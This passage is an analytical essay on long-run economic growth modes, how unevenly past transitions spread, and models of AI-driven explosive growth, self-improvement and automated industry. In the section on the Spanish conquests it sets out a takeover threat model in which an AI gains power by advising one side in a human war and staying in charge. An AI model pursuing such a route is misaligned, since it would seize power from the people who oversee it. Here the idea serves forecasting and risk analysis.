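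Bad data are a problem for growth modes too. One of the estimates behind Hanson's hunting mode is a population of half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman traced it to a 1984 paper that multiplies an inhabited area by a population density, but the paper's two numbers give 9.65 million. When Roodman asked about the discrepancy, the paper's author readily assumed there was a mistake.

Christiano mainly argues that without good data one should prefer the simpler theory. A series of separate exponentials, he says, needs more adjustable numbers and fits growth after 1500 badly. He accepts a possible break with the arrival of farming, when people began to get more of their food from growing it than from finding it. Garfinkel replies that farming and industrial economies differ in energy, transport, education and research, so it wouldn't be strange if they also grew at different rates. Neither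 argument seems decisive, and both depend mainly on how much weight one gives to simplicity.

The hyperbola that Hanson tried had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The poor fit counts against a fixed curve but much less against Roodman's model, which predicts each observation from the one before, so a plague doesn't keep adding to the error for centuries afterwards.

### Two centuries of steadier growth

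The data since 1800 are much better, and they fit continuous acceleration less well. Output per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 without speeding up much, even though the economy has become vastly larger. Anyone who argues that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger has to explain this.

Roodman answers that steady growth needs explaining too. The economist Robert Solow's standard model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate whatever the size of the economy. In Roodman's models, constant growth is almost impossible if output can feed back into technology and population as well as capital. One proposed explanation for steady growth is steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth per head hardly changed. Ideas may be getting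 harder to find, but that doesn't do much to explain steady growth either. American data suggest that each time technology doubles, a dollar of research adds only about an eighth as much to it as before. In Roodman's example economy, a constant level of output would still be unstable unless the dollar's contribution fell to about a five-hundredth with each doubling.

So he thinks the last two centuries may be a pause in the acceleration. That is possible, and Britain's growth has been less steady than America's. British output per head roughly doubled in the 19th century and grew fivefold in the 20th. But the observed growth is no less steady because the theory explaining it is weak.

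Roodman's own test also counts against his model. He fitted the model to data up to each date and measured how surprising the next observation was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier history, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low surprises would be mixed at random. A run of high ones during industrialisation followed by a run of low ones looks more like a step up in the growth rate than continuous acceleration.

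Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that modern progress has been slower than even exponential growth. They measure progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In their additive model, TFP grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as in the usual model. If American TFP was 1 in 1947 and rose by 0.025 every year, its growth rate started at 2.5% and had halved by 1987, when TFP had doubled. In the hyperbolic equation, additive growth in TFP means B = −1.

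They compared the two models by how well each forecast TFP ten years ahead. For the United States, the additive model's typical error was 0.26, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1, and the exponential model's was 0.40. They gave exponential growth a 90% prior, but after updating on data up to 2022, nearly all the weight was on the additive model. It also did better in 22 of 23 countries. TFP rose in roughly a straight line even in Taiwan and South Korea during their years of "miracle growth", though the evidence for China was ambiguous.

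This is strong evidence against smooth acceleration in productivity since about 1930. It isn't direct evidence about GWP, which also grows with the number of workers and machines. Even output per hour rises faster than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worth building more capital. More importantly, the straight line has changed slope. The yearly increase in American TFP more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, from about 0.02 to about 0.07 on the scale where 1890 is 1. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that productivity at the technological frontier grew along one line from 1650 to 1830, a steeper one from 1830 to 1930, and an even steeper one since. Neither of their models could have predicted the change in the 1930s. Additive growth within each period is therefore compatible with acceleration between periods, a pattern that looks more like Hanson's steps than Roodman's curve.

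### Another acceleration, with no date

Whether growth came in distinct modes or accelerated continuously, the world economy has sped up by large factors as it grew, and nothing in the long record suggests that today's 3% a year is a ceiling. Garfinkel's one-off transition gives less reason to expect another speed-up but doesn't rule one out. Another speed-up would need a cause, though. Growth used to speed up through more births. That mechanism has largely stopped working, but AI Impacts notes that this limit might not apply if machines could substitute for human labour.

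The two readings differ on how much warning there would be. On Hanson's account, a new mode could go from unnoticeable to dominant within a few years. If growth instead follows the hyperbolic curve, it would pass through 5% and 10% a year first, which would take decades from today's rate.

The dates are another matter. Curves of the same general shape reach infinity in very different years, depending on which data one fits.

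| Data fitted | Fitted by | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 1300–1950 | AI Impacts | late 20th century |
| World output, two million BC to 2000 | Hanson | 2004 |
| De Long's output series, 10,000 BC to 2000 | Roodman | 2022 |
| World population, AD 0–1958 | von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 |
| Roodman's output series, 10,000 BC to 2000 | Roodman | 2031 |
| The same series, to 2019 | Roodman | 2047 |
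| World output, AD 500–1000 | AI Impacts | about 2100 |
| World population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | Roodman | 2175 |

In the two rows for Roodman's own output series, adding 19 years of data delayed the projected explosion by 16 years, because growth in those years didn't speed up as the model expected. Growth has presumably continued to fall short of the model since then. A curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies world economic growth of about 9% in 2026, almost three times the IMF's figure of 3.1%. Keeping Roodman's B but starting from 3.1% growth puts infinity about 59 years away, in the mid-2080s. Growth would pass 30% a year about seven years before that, in the late 2070s rather than around 2040. If growth stays at 3.1%, repeating the calculation in any later year will again put infinity about 59 years away.

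## How unevenly earlier accelerations spread

World totals show when growth sped up but not how it was distributed. If world output doubles, every region may have doubled its output, or one may have grown tenfold while the others hardly changed. Humans, farming and industry each started with a small part of the population, and each time that group gained relative to everyone else, though by very different amounts.

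In *History of Transition Inequality*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared those gains by counting descendants. On this measure, a first mover gains if its share of later people's ancestry exceeds its initial share of the population. This makes it possible to compare bands of hunters with industrial countries, but it makes the spread of industry look much less unequal than income figures do.

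### Humans and farmers

Of the earlier accelerations, the rise of humans came closest to one small group displacing all others. By Hanson's account, our ancestors went through a few bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive. Later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones, and groups of about seventy people settled Polynesia and the Americas. Geneticists have since found that people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, so the displaced populations did make a small genetic contribution.

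A group can become almost completely dominant without growing fast if no one else can learn what it knows. Other species couldn't copy the first humans, because whatever improved human brains passed only from parent to child. The human lineage could spread only by multiplying and displacing others, which it did extremely slowly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says about 10,000 protohumans grew to four million hunters over most of two million years.

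A few of the four million hunters began to farm, and their communities soon made up most of the world's population. Fourie, in *3. Why are the Danes so Individualistic?*, counts at least seven places where people took up farming, including the Middle East, West Africa, East Asia and Central America, so these farmers were not a single group. Farming did not make its pioneers better off. They were substantially shorter than hunters, a sign of poor nutrition. Their advantage was in numbers, because farming a piece of land feeds far more people than hunting on it.

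Hunters could also survive by learning to farm. Hanson estimated that invading farmers contributed 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and that the rest came from locals who took up farming fast enough. Since he wrote, geneticists have sequenced ancient DNA in bulk and found that migrants replaced most of the local population in parts of Europe, including Britain, so his range is probably too low there.

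Even societies that successfully copied others' methods were slow to do so. Farming began in the Middle East around 9500 BC and reached Britain around 4000 BC, and some societies kept hunting and gathering until modern times.

### Britain's share of world output

The data for industry are much better. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1870, from 1.1% to 9%. His figures adjust for price differences between countries and exclude Britain's colonies.

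| Year | Britain's share of world output | Western Europe's share of world output | Britain's share of Western Europe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 18% | 6% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 22% | 13% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 23% | 23% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 33% | 27% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 33% | 25% |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 21% | 16% |

The size of the rise in Britain's share depends heavily on the starting date. The share tripled between 1700 and 1870 but rose by only about 70% between 1820 and 1870. Much of the eightfold rise from 1500 therefore came before there were many factories, and the 1500 figure is the least certain in the table.

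In 1500, Britain's economy was about 6.5 doublings behind the rest of the world's combined. In 1870, when Britain's relative size peaked, it was still 3.3 doublings behind. The country that started the Industrial Revolution had closed roughly half the gap in 370 years, and it then fell back as other countries industrialised.

One reason is that Britain, the pioneer, didn't grow very fast. English output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and British output grew by about 2% a year from then until the early 20th century, doubling every 35 years. That gave other countries decades to copy British machines and hire the people who knew how to build them. Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but textile mills were running in America and continental Europe long before then.

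Hanson argued that the Industrial Revolution is best treated as a Western European event, in which Britain gained little on its neighbours. Maddison's figures contradict this for the first few centuries. Between 1500 and 1870, Britain's share of Western European output more than quadrupled, while Western Europe's share of world output less than doubled. Most of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output was therefore a gain on other Europeans. Its neighbours had made up much of the difference by the late 20th century, so Hanson's description fits the eventual outcome better than the process that led to it.

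### Who caught up

Most countries outside Europe and its offshoots fell far behind. Historians call this the Great Divergence, after Kenneth Pomeranz's book of that name. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries until industry sped up growth in some of them, and discusses whether AI could do the same.

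According to ChatGDP, a blog by a grant-maker who works on growth in poor countries, output per head in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The gap could widen this much without Mali getting poorer, because a difference in growth of 0.7 percentage points a year multiplies a gap by five in 225 years. At 2% growth a year, output per head takes about 160 years to rise 25-fold, the size of the present gap.

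New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. ChatGDP cites the economists Comin and Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones after six to eight years. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology after it arrives has widened. A few computers in a capital city count as arrival, though they add little to national output. So if an invention reaches Mali within a few years, that is weak evidence that Mali's economy will grow as the inventing country's did.

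A few countries caught up or came close. On Maddison's estimates, Japan's output per head rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to over two-thirds in 1973. It grew by 8% a year over that period, a rate that neither Britain nor America ever sustained for so long. South Korea's output per head rose from about 9% of the American level in 1950 to over 60% in 2008, and China's from about 5% in 1978 to over 20% in 2008. Latecomers can catch up because they install machines and methods that the leader had to invent.

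In a comment that ChatGDP quotes, Rasmus Andersen says these countries managed it by using low wages to break into export markets, then reinvesting the earnings in machinery. He also points out that such cases are exceptions, and that many countries never completed even the earlier rounds of industrialisation. Electricity is still unreliable or missing in much of the world. An average lag between leaders and followers is therefore too optimistic, because it treats countries that may never catch up as merely late.

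### Regions cut off by rising seas

Even Mali could import machines and ideas. Only societies with no outside contact can show how growth proceeds without any diffusion. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found such a case at the end of the last ice age. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* recounts that rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia about 12,000 years ago. They also cut off Tasmania from the Australian mainland, and the small Flinders Island from both.

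Kremer's theory of population and ideas implies that, if the regions started with similar technology, the largest should have progressed fastest and been the most densely populated by 1500. These are his figures.

| Region | Land area, km² | People around 1500 | People per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 485 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 2.6 |
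| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 1.8–7.4 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology. The Old World had ocean-going ships and guns. The Americas had farming and cities but no iron tools, and Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of the mainland. The people of Flinders Island died out thousands of years after the sea cut them off.

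Collins reports in *More people, more ideas* that density rises with land area across the five regions. Tasmania doesn't quite fit this pattern. It had about 4,000 people in the 18th century, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), or six per 100 km², more than twice Kremer's figure for Australia. Much of Australia is desert, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Kremer, but it shows that density depends on the land as well as on technology. Many later estimates of the population of the Americas are also several times higher than 14 million, which would narrow the density gap with the Old World without changing the order.

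Tasmania's people seem to have lost skills. Their ancestors, who walked there from Australia 34,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools, but by the 18th century Tasmanians hunted with rocks and crude clubs. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this in 2004 with a model in which most learners end up a little worse than their teacher. Complex skills survive if the population is large enough that a few learners surpass the teacher and others can copy them, but in a small population this happens too rarely and the skills decay. He concluded that Tasmania's population had at some point fallen below the number needed to maintain its skills.

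Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences, such as climate and the plants and animals suitable for farming. Population also poorly predicts which region leads when regions are in contact. Industry began in Britain, although China and India had far more people. Still, the separated regions show how large a gap can become without contact. The Old World ended up about 190 times as densely populated as Australia. If they started at the same density, a difference in growth of 0.04 percentage points a year would have been enough to produce that gap.

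Complete isolation favoured the largest region, which counts against the idea that a small project could win by keeping its discoveries to itself. A project that neither shared ideas nor received them would be in Tasmania's position. But a modern laboratory can read everything others publish while publishing nothing, so it would have the world's ideas plus its own. We can't estimate from these regions how large a lead this would give, because the sea blocked ideas in both directions.

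### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, regions long separated from Europe, are the best historical examples of small groups winning enormous power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168. Each brought down an empire of millions within a few years. Spain's economy wasn't growing noticeably faster than theirs, so dominance doesn't require faster growth.

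*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a discussion of Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, in which the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas came up. One commenter, JoshuaFox, argued that conquest couldn't have been a fluke because it happened twice. He also said the Spaniards had no reinforcements, but Cortés took over the soldiers of a second Spanish expedition that had come to arrest him. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much to disease and local allies. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before the final siege, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought alongside Cortés. An epidemic had probably killed one Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived.

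Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. It might take over by advising one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward. This answers the point about allies well, because recruiting them was part of how the Spaniards won, but it doesn't address disease, which the Spaniards neither planned nor understood.

The conquests are weaker evidence about a small group outgrowing its peers. The steel, horses and germs came from 12,000 years of development across the Old World, and many other European expeditions carried the same things. If Cortés had failed, somebody else would probably have tried within a few years, because Cortés was far ahead of the Aztecs but not of other Spaniards. An AI project in his position would need a lead over other projects comparable to his lead over the Aztecs, or would have to strike before they did.

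### Hanson's trend and Yudkowsky's objection

Hanson thought first movers had gained less with each transition. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, while early farmers left descendants alongside those of the people they taught to farm. He wrote that Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and that it seemed unlikely that more than half of people today descend from those Europeans. He put the gain in their share at a factor of less than 2.5, although an increase from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8.

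The trend depends heavily on how one measures gains. Hanson granted that Europeans had gained more in output than in descendants, and the Mali example shows how much more. A group's starting size also limits how much its share of the population can grow. A group that starts with 18% of the population can't increase its share more than 5.6-fold, while a band of a hundred in a population of a million could do so ten-thousandfold. So a smaller gain may partly reflect a larger starting group.

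The next day, in Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three explanations:

- Fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy, which gives a successful lineage less time to outbreed the others.
- People can pass on a discovery without replacing those who lack it.
- Groups that depend on one another through trade find it harder to displace one another.

He inferred that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

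He admitted that the first explanation is sensitive to the length of a generation. For AI it could imply the opposite, because software can copy itself in minutes and would go through thousands of generations in even a very short doubling time. The other two explanations seem stronger. Later that year, in a debate published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he again said that farming and industry had produced less unequal outcomes than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily.

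His opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected to putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category. A prediction that Socrates will die of hemlock can be based on other people's deaths or on what the poison does to nerves and muscles, but only the second kind of prediction still works when the case is new. Yudkowsky argued that human brains did the inventing through both farming and industry and stayed much the same. An AI that redesigned itself would change the thing that does the inventing, so the earlier pattern might not hold. His *Surprised by Brains* imagines two observers who have seen evolution but never intelligence. When one predicts that brains and language will open a new era of design, the other, a sceptic, takes this to mean a speed advantage of about 50%.

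Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and that people have to reason about new things with concepts learned from older ones. His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where researchers had tested them for decades. He still gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky is right that past cases are a poor guide once their causes change, but this doesn't show that the next transition will be more uneven. Hanson had also named causes, and we can ask whether they would still operate. *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a comment from the LessWrong side of the debate, discusses the sharing of discoveries. It says that AIs might trade improvements to their own minds, though it considers this unlikely. A human couldn't install a better algorithm in their cortex. This is a strong reason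 to think that unaided people could fall behind AIs, much as other apes fell behind humans. It is a weaker reason to think that one project would leave the others behind, because rival projects' AIs could run the same algorithm if they got hold of it.

### How far three cases go

No single workshop or company outgrew the world in any of the three transitions. A country and then a region led the industrial one, farming started in at least seven places, and the first humans were a population of thousands. But such an outcome can still be fairly likely in a fourth transition. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from very few cases, puts the chance at one in five. That estimate assumes the fourth transition resembles the first three, none of which had a technology that could redesign itself.

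The record is more useful on how long imitation took. The size of a lead depends on how many times the leader's economy doubles during the delay. Farming took about 5,500 years to spread from the Middle East to Britain, or six doublings at Hanson's fitted rate. Japan began to industrialise about a century after Britain, or three doublings at Britain's rate of growth. On that comparison, imitation sped up even more than growth did, which supports Hanson. If one uses Mali instead of Japan, the delay is over 200 years so far, or about six doublings, the same as for farming.

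If the leader's economy doubled every year, a delay of three doublings would last only three years. The internet, one of the fastest technologies to spread, took six years to get from rich countries to poor ones. With annual doubling, a six-year delay would leave the leader 64 times as far ahead as before.

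## How AI could shorten the world's doubling time

For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up. That loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI might restore it by letting an economy spend its output directly on new workers, in the form of computers and robots. The speed of growth would then depend on what the economy can reinvest in and the return it gets.

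### Why more machines aren't enough

Economists describe output with a production function, a formula for what an economy can make from what it has. A simple one is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines and tools), L is labour, and A is technology, all the knowledge that lets the same workers and machines produce more. The exponents add to one, so doubling capital and labour together doubles output, as one would expect from building a second copy of every factory and hiring a second workforce to run it.

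Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Doubling output takes ten times as much capital. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this is because a fixed number of workers eventually have as many machines as they can run. But an economy with ten times the capital has ten times as much to repair and replace, and only twice the output to pay for it. Eventually all its saving goes to replacement, and growth from capital alone stops.

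Lasting growth therefore has to come from labour or technology. If technology improves while capital and labour double, output more than doubles, as in Roodman's example economy. But research also requires people, the one input an economy can't manufacture.

### When output can buy labour

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what happens if it can. Suppose that an AI system able to do a worker's job costs a fixed amount to build. The economy can now spend its savings on labour as well as on capital. Counting AI workers as part of its productive stock,

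growth rate = saving rate × (yearly output / value of the stock) − wear.

The ratio in brackets falls as capital grows if labour is fixed. If the economy can buy more labour, the ratio stays the same however large the economy gets, because doubling all inputs doubles output. Growth then continues for as long as the economy reinvests.

Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital at $70 trillion. Yearly output was about $28 trillion, or 40 cents for each dollar of capital. Saving 20% of that output funds eight cents of investment per dollar of capital, most of which replaces what has worn out.

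Now suppose that $15,000 buys the computing needed to do one person's work. At first, each extra worker would add about $119,000 a year to output, which is labour's 70% share of output divided among 165 million workers. It would be profitable to build huge numbers of AI workers, until a dollar spent on them earned no more than a dollar spent on other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu's results imply that each dollar of capital, including AI workers, would then yield about $1.50 of output a year. If the economy saved 20% of that output, it would add 30 cents a year to each dollar of capital, ignoring wear. Even without new inventions, it would grow by 30% a year, double in 2.6 years and be 14 times as large after ten years.

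The $15,000 is the weakest number in the example. It is the 2023 price of enough computing to match the human brain, using a best guess of about 10^15 operations a second, and it leaves out robot bodies. If the brain performs ten times as many, the growth rate drops to about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, so falling prices would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years. If the stock wore out faster, at 30% a year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output to grow at the same rate. East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western ones generally haven't.

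Technology makes the growth superexponential. The estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply that doubling research effort eventually raises American productivity by about 25%. If research grows in proportion to the stock, each doubling of the stock raises the growth rate by a quarter, from 30% a year to 37%, then 47%, then 58%. After ten years, the stock in the example is 60 times its starting size, compared with 14 times if growth had stayed at 30%.

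The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises such results for resting on a knife-edge. If doubling all the inputs slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit. This is true over an unlimited future but matters less over a realistic one. In the example without new technology, if doubling the stock multiplied output by 2^0.95 instead of 2, growth would still be 21% a year once the stock was a thousand times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu find that once research is included, the exponent could be as low as 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating.

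The stronger assumption is that AI can replace workers in nearly everything. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys models that differ in this and other assumptions, with results ranging from slower growth than today's to infinite output at a finite date.

### Hanson's model and the case for explosive growth

In 2001, Hanson modelled how machine labour could affect economic growth. In his model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, expensive machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, but eventually they do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence is widely used and by around 40% a year afterwards, which shortens the doubling time from about 16 years to about two.

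The jump comes mainly from Hanson's assumption that computing capacity improves by about 40% a year. Once computers are the workforce, labour grows about as fast as computing does. Erdil and Besiroglu use a somewhat slower price trend of 32% a year. With that figure, the model would presumably give growth close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

This two-year doubling time is about fifty times as long as the two weeks that Hanson had got a year earlier by extrapolating growth modes. Unlike that extrapolation, the two-year figure has a mechanism behind it, so it seems the better starting point for anyone who thinks machines will do most of the work.

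In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked whether economics gave a good reason to rule out explosive growth this century, given that output per head in the richest countries had grown by a steady 2% a year since 1900. He concluded that it didn't, for three reasons:

- The loop between people and ideas can explain both the acceleration before about 1880 and, because births then fell, the steadier growth since. If AI systems could do people's work in production and research, output would lead to more AI systems, and the loop would close again.
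- Models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth if one changes a single assumption and lets capital replace labour.
- Growth has sped up greatly before. Someone who trusts no particular theory shouldn't treat 120 years of steady growth as proof that it can't do so again.

The first two arguments both rely on increasing returns to the inputs that an economy can accumulate, as Davidson says, so both would fail if AI turned out to be a poor substitute for people. The third argument doesn't need that assumption, but it is only a reason not to rule out explosive growth.

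Under the same theory, growth would probably slow without such AI. Ideas get harder to find, and in the past rich countries made up for this by employing ever more researchers. That will probably become harder as population growth slows. Davidson therefore found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

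Their review names three drivers of explosive growth. Two of them, a digital workforce that can expand quickly and increasing returns from adding new technology, appear in the American example above. The third is a single large rise in output as AI takes over most tasks, which could happen even if growth later returned to normal.

Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of all tasks practically free, while people still have to do the other tenth. Everyone can move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the effort on each of them by ten. The gain in output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At a degree of substitutability that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, output rises a hundredfold. If output grew at a steady rate and reached that level within 17 years, the growth would count as explosive.

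They regard this as the weakest of their three arguments. The hundredfold rise depends on the generous assumption that AI effort on the automated tasks is almost unlimited, but they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If AI added only nine times the effort that people now put into each task, output could rise at most tenfold. The rise could also take many decades. In a preliminary paper on automation, Jones and Tonetti find output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, because the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others.

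### When AI does the research on AI

The discussion so far has assumed that AI workers stay as capable as their designers made them, but they could also work on improving AI. If AI progress accelerated because AI was improving its own software, without more hardware, that would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether one could happen depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a developer's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can then run 200,000 of them. The next doubling requires more research because the researchers have already found the easiest improvements. If it requires exactly twice as much, the larger workforce again takes a year, and progress is exponential. If it requires 1.4 times as much, the second doubling takes about eight and a half months. If it requires four times as much,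 it takes two years, and progress slows.

Acceleration therefore requires that doubling all the research done so far yield more than one doubling of efficiency. In the three cases, it yields one doubling, two doublings and half a doubling. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research on algorithms don't settle whether the true number is above or below one, but there is a good chance that it is above.

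Better algorithms can also speed up research in more than one way, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds the effects together. First, better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find. Second, they make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of each effect is the percentage by which it raises the yearly improvement when algorithms get 1% better. If the strengths are 0.5 and 0.6, they add up to 1.1. Because this total is above one, progress accelerates without more people or chips, although neither effect would be enough alone.

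The approach builds on a 2026 model by Davidson and several co-authors, which treats AI as one part of the whole economy and includes spillovers between fields. For example, better AI might help engineers design better chips, which would let more AI researchers run. Software research could then be part of an accelerating loop even if it couldn't sustain one by itself. A loop that depends on new chip factories would be much slower than one that depends only on software, because factories take time to build.

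Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI is to the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. They call this calculation rough, and engineers' reports are an uncertain measure of research productivity. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, so being below the threshold now is only weak evidence that AI will stay below it over the next few years.

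Another problem with the simple condition is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do the work of any leading researcher, which Tadepalli (2026) finds implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He separates efficiency, how much research AI gets out of each chip, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of automated researchers must wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

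Tadepalli measured capability by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. For efficiency, he used existing estimates of progress in algorithms, which differ by a factor of ten. He estimated that doubling research effort yields 3.45 doublings of his capability measure and 1.07 doublings of efficiency, but the 95% ranges for both extend well below one. When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges, a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the draws.

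How far the return is above one matters more than whether it is above one. At his central estimate, the explosion would be slow. If efficiency is the limit and its return is 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of one year, progress would take about 11 years, or 15 doublings, to become twice as fast. At the top of his range, 2.52, each doubling would take a third less time than the last.

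His model leaves out the computing needed to train new systems and run experiments, so it may overstate the chance of an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to another omission that could lead models to understate it. Models based on efficiency include only how efficiently AI does its present work, but AI researchers could also make AI more intelligent.

Ord focuses mainly on how such explosions end. Each round of improvement takes time, because a better system has to be built before it can help with the next one. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, AI can't reach infinite capability at a finite date, no matter how large the improvement in each round. Its capability could still grow faster than exponentially, as in one of Ord's examples, where the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. The hyperbolic equation doesn't allow for this middle case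 between exponential growth and infinity at a finite date.

None of this adds much to GWP until AI also speeds up the rest of the economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that fitting a century of ordinary technological progress into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. They think AI could supply many times that growth once it matched human researchers, even after allowing for slow experiments.

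A century of technological progress in ten years would not be enough by itself to produce explosive growth. At the 1.25% a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for ordinary progress, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. Under the production function above, with a fixed human workforce and enough new capital to keep pace, fitting that improvement into a decade would make output grow by about 19% a year and double roughly every four years. Reaching 30% a year would require even faster research or a workforce that the economy could manufacture.

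### How fast factories and robots could multiply

Software can copy itself in minutes, but an economy that manufactures its workers also has to build mines, power stations and factories for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from present construction times, which are about one to three years for new power plants and high-tech factories, excluding permit delays. In their simplified example, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and 75% of factories do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every 2.5 years. The example assumes that the factories can make everything a new factory needs, including robots and chips.

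Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replaces the assumed two years with a calculation based on government data. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, could soon do physical work through robots. His calculation starts with American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and a machinery maker needs steel. Binder adds how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

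The resulting doubling time is about a year, assuming American production methods from 2017. The economy would have much more machinery, metal and construction than today's, and far fewer consumer goods. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* and Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, show how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Automated economy | Doubling time |
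|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories running at emergency levels | 11 months |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, battery and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| All output reinvested, factories running at current levels, robots and computing ten times as expensive | just over two years |

Davidson and Rose Hadshar similarly estimated in 2025 that a doubling would take about a year once AI and robots do all the work, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. All these estimates assume full automation, which is the assumption most in doubt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But if that assumption holds, a doubling time of one to three years doesn't require exotic technology.

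Much shorter figures usually come from looking at robots alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could do $250,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in under six months. Binder calculates a payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot. But the whole economy in his model still takes about a year to double, because extra robots produce little without extra factories and electricity. The payback times also assume today's wages, which competition from billions of robots would very likely push down.

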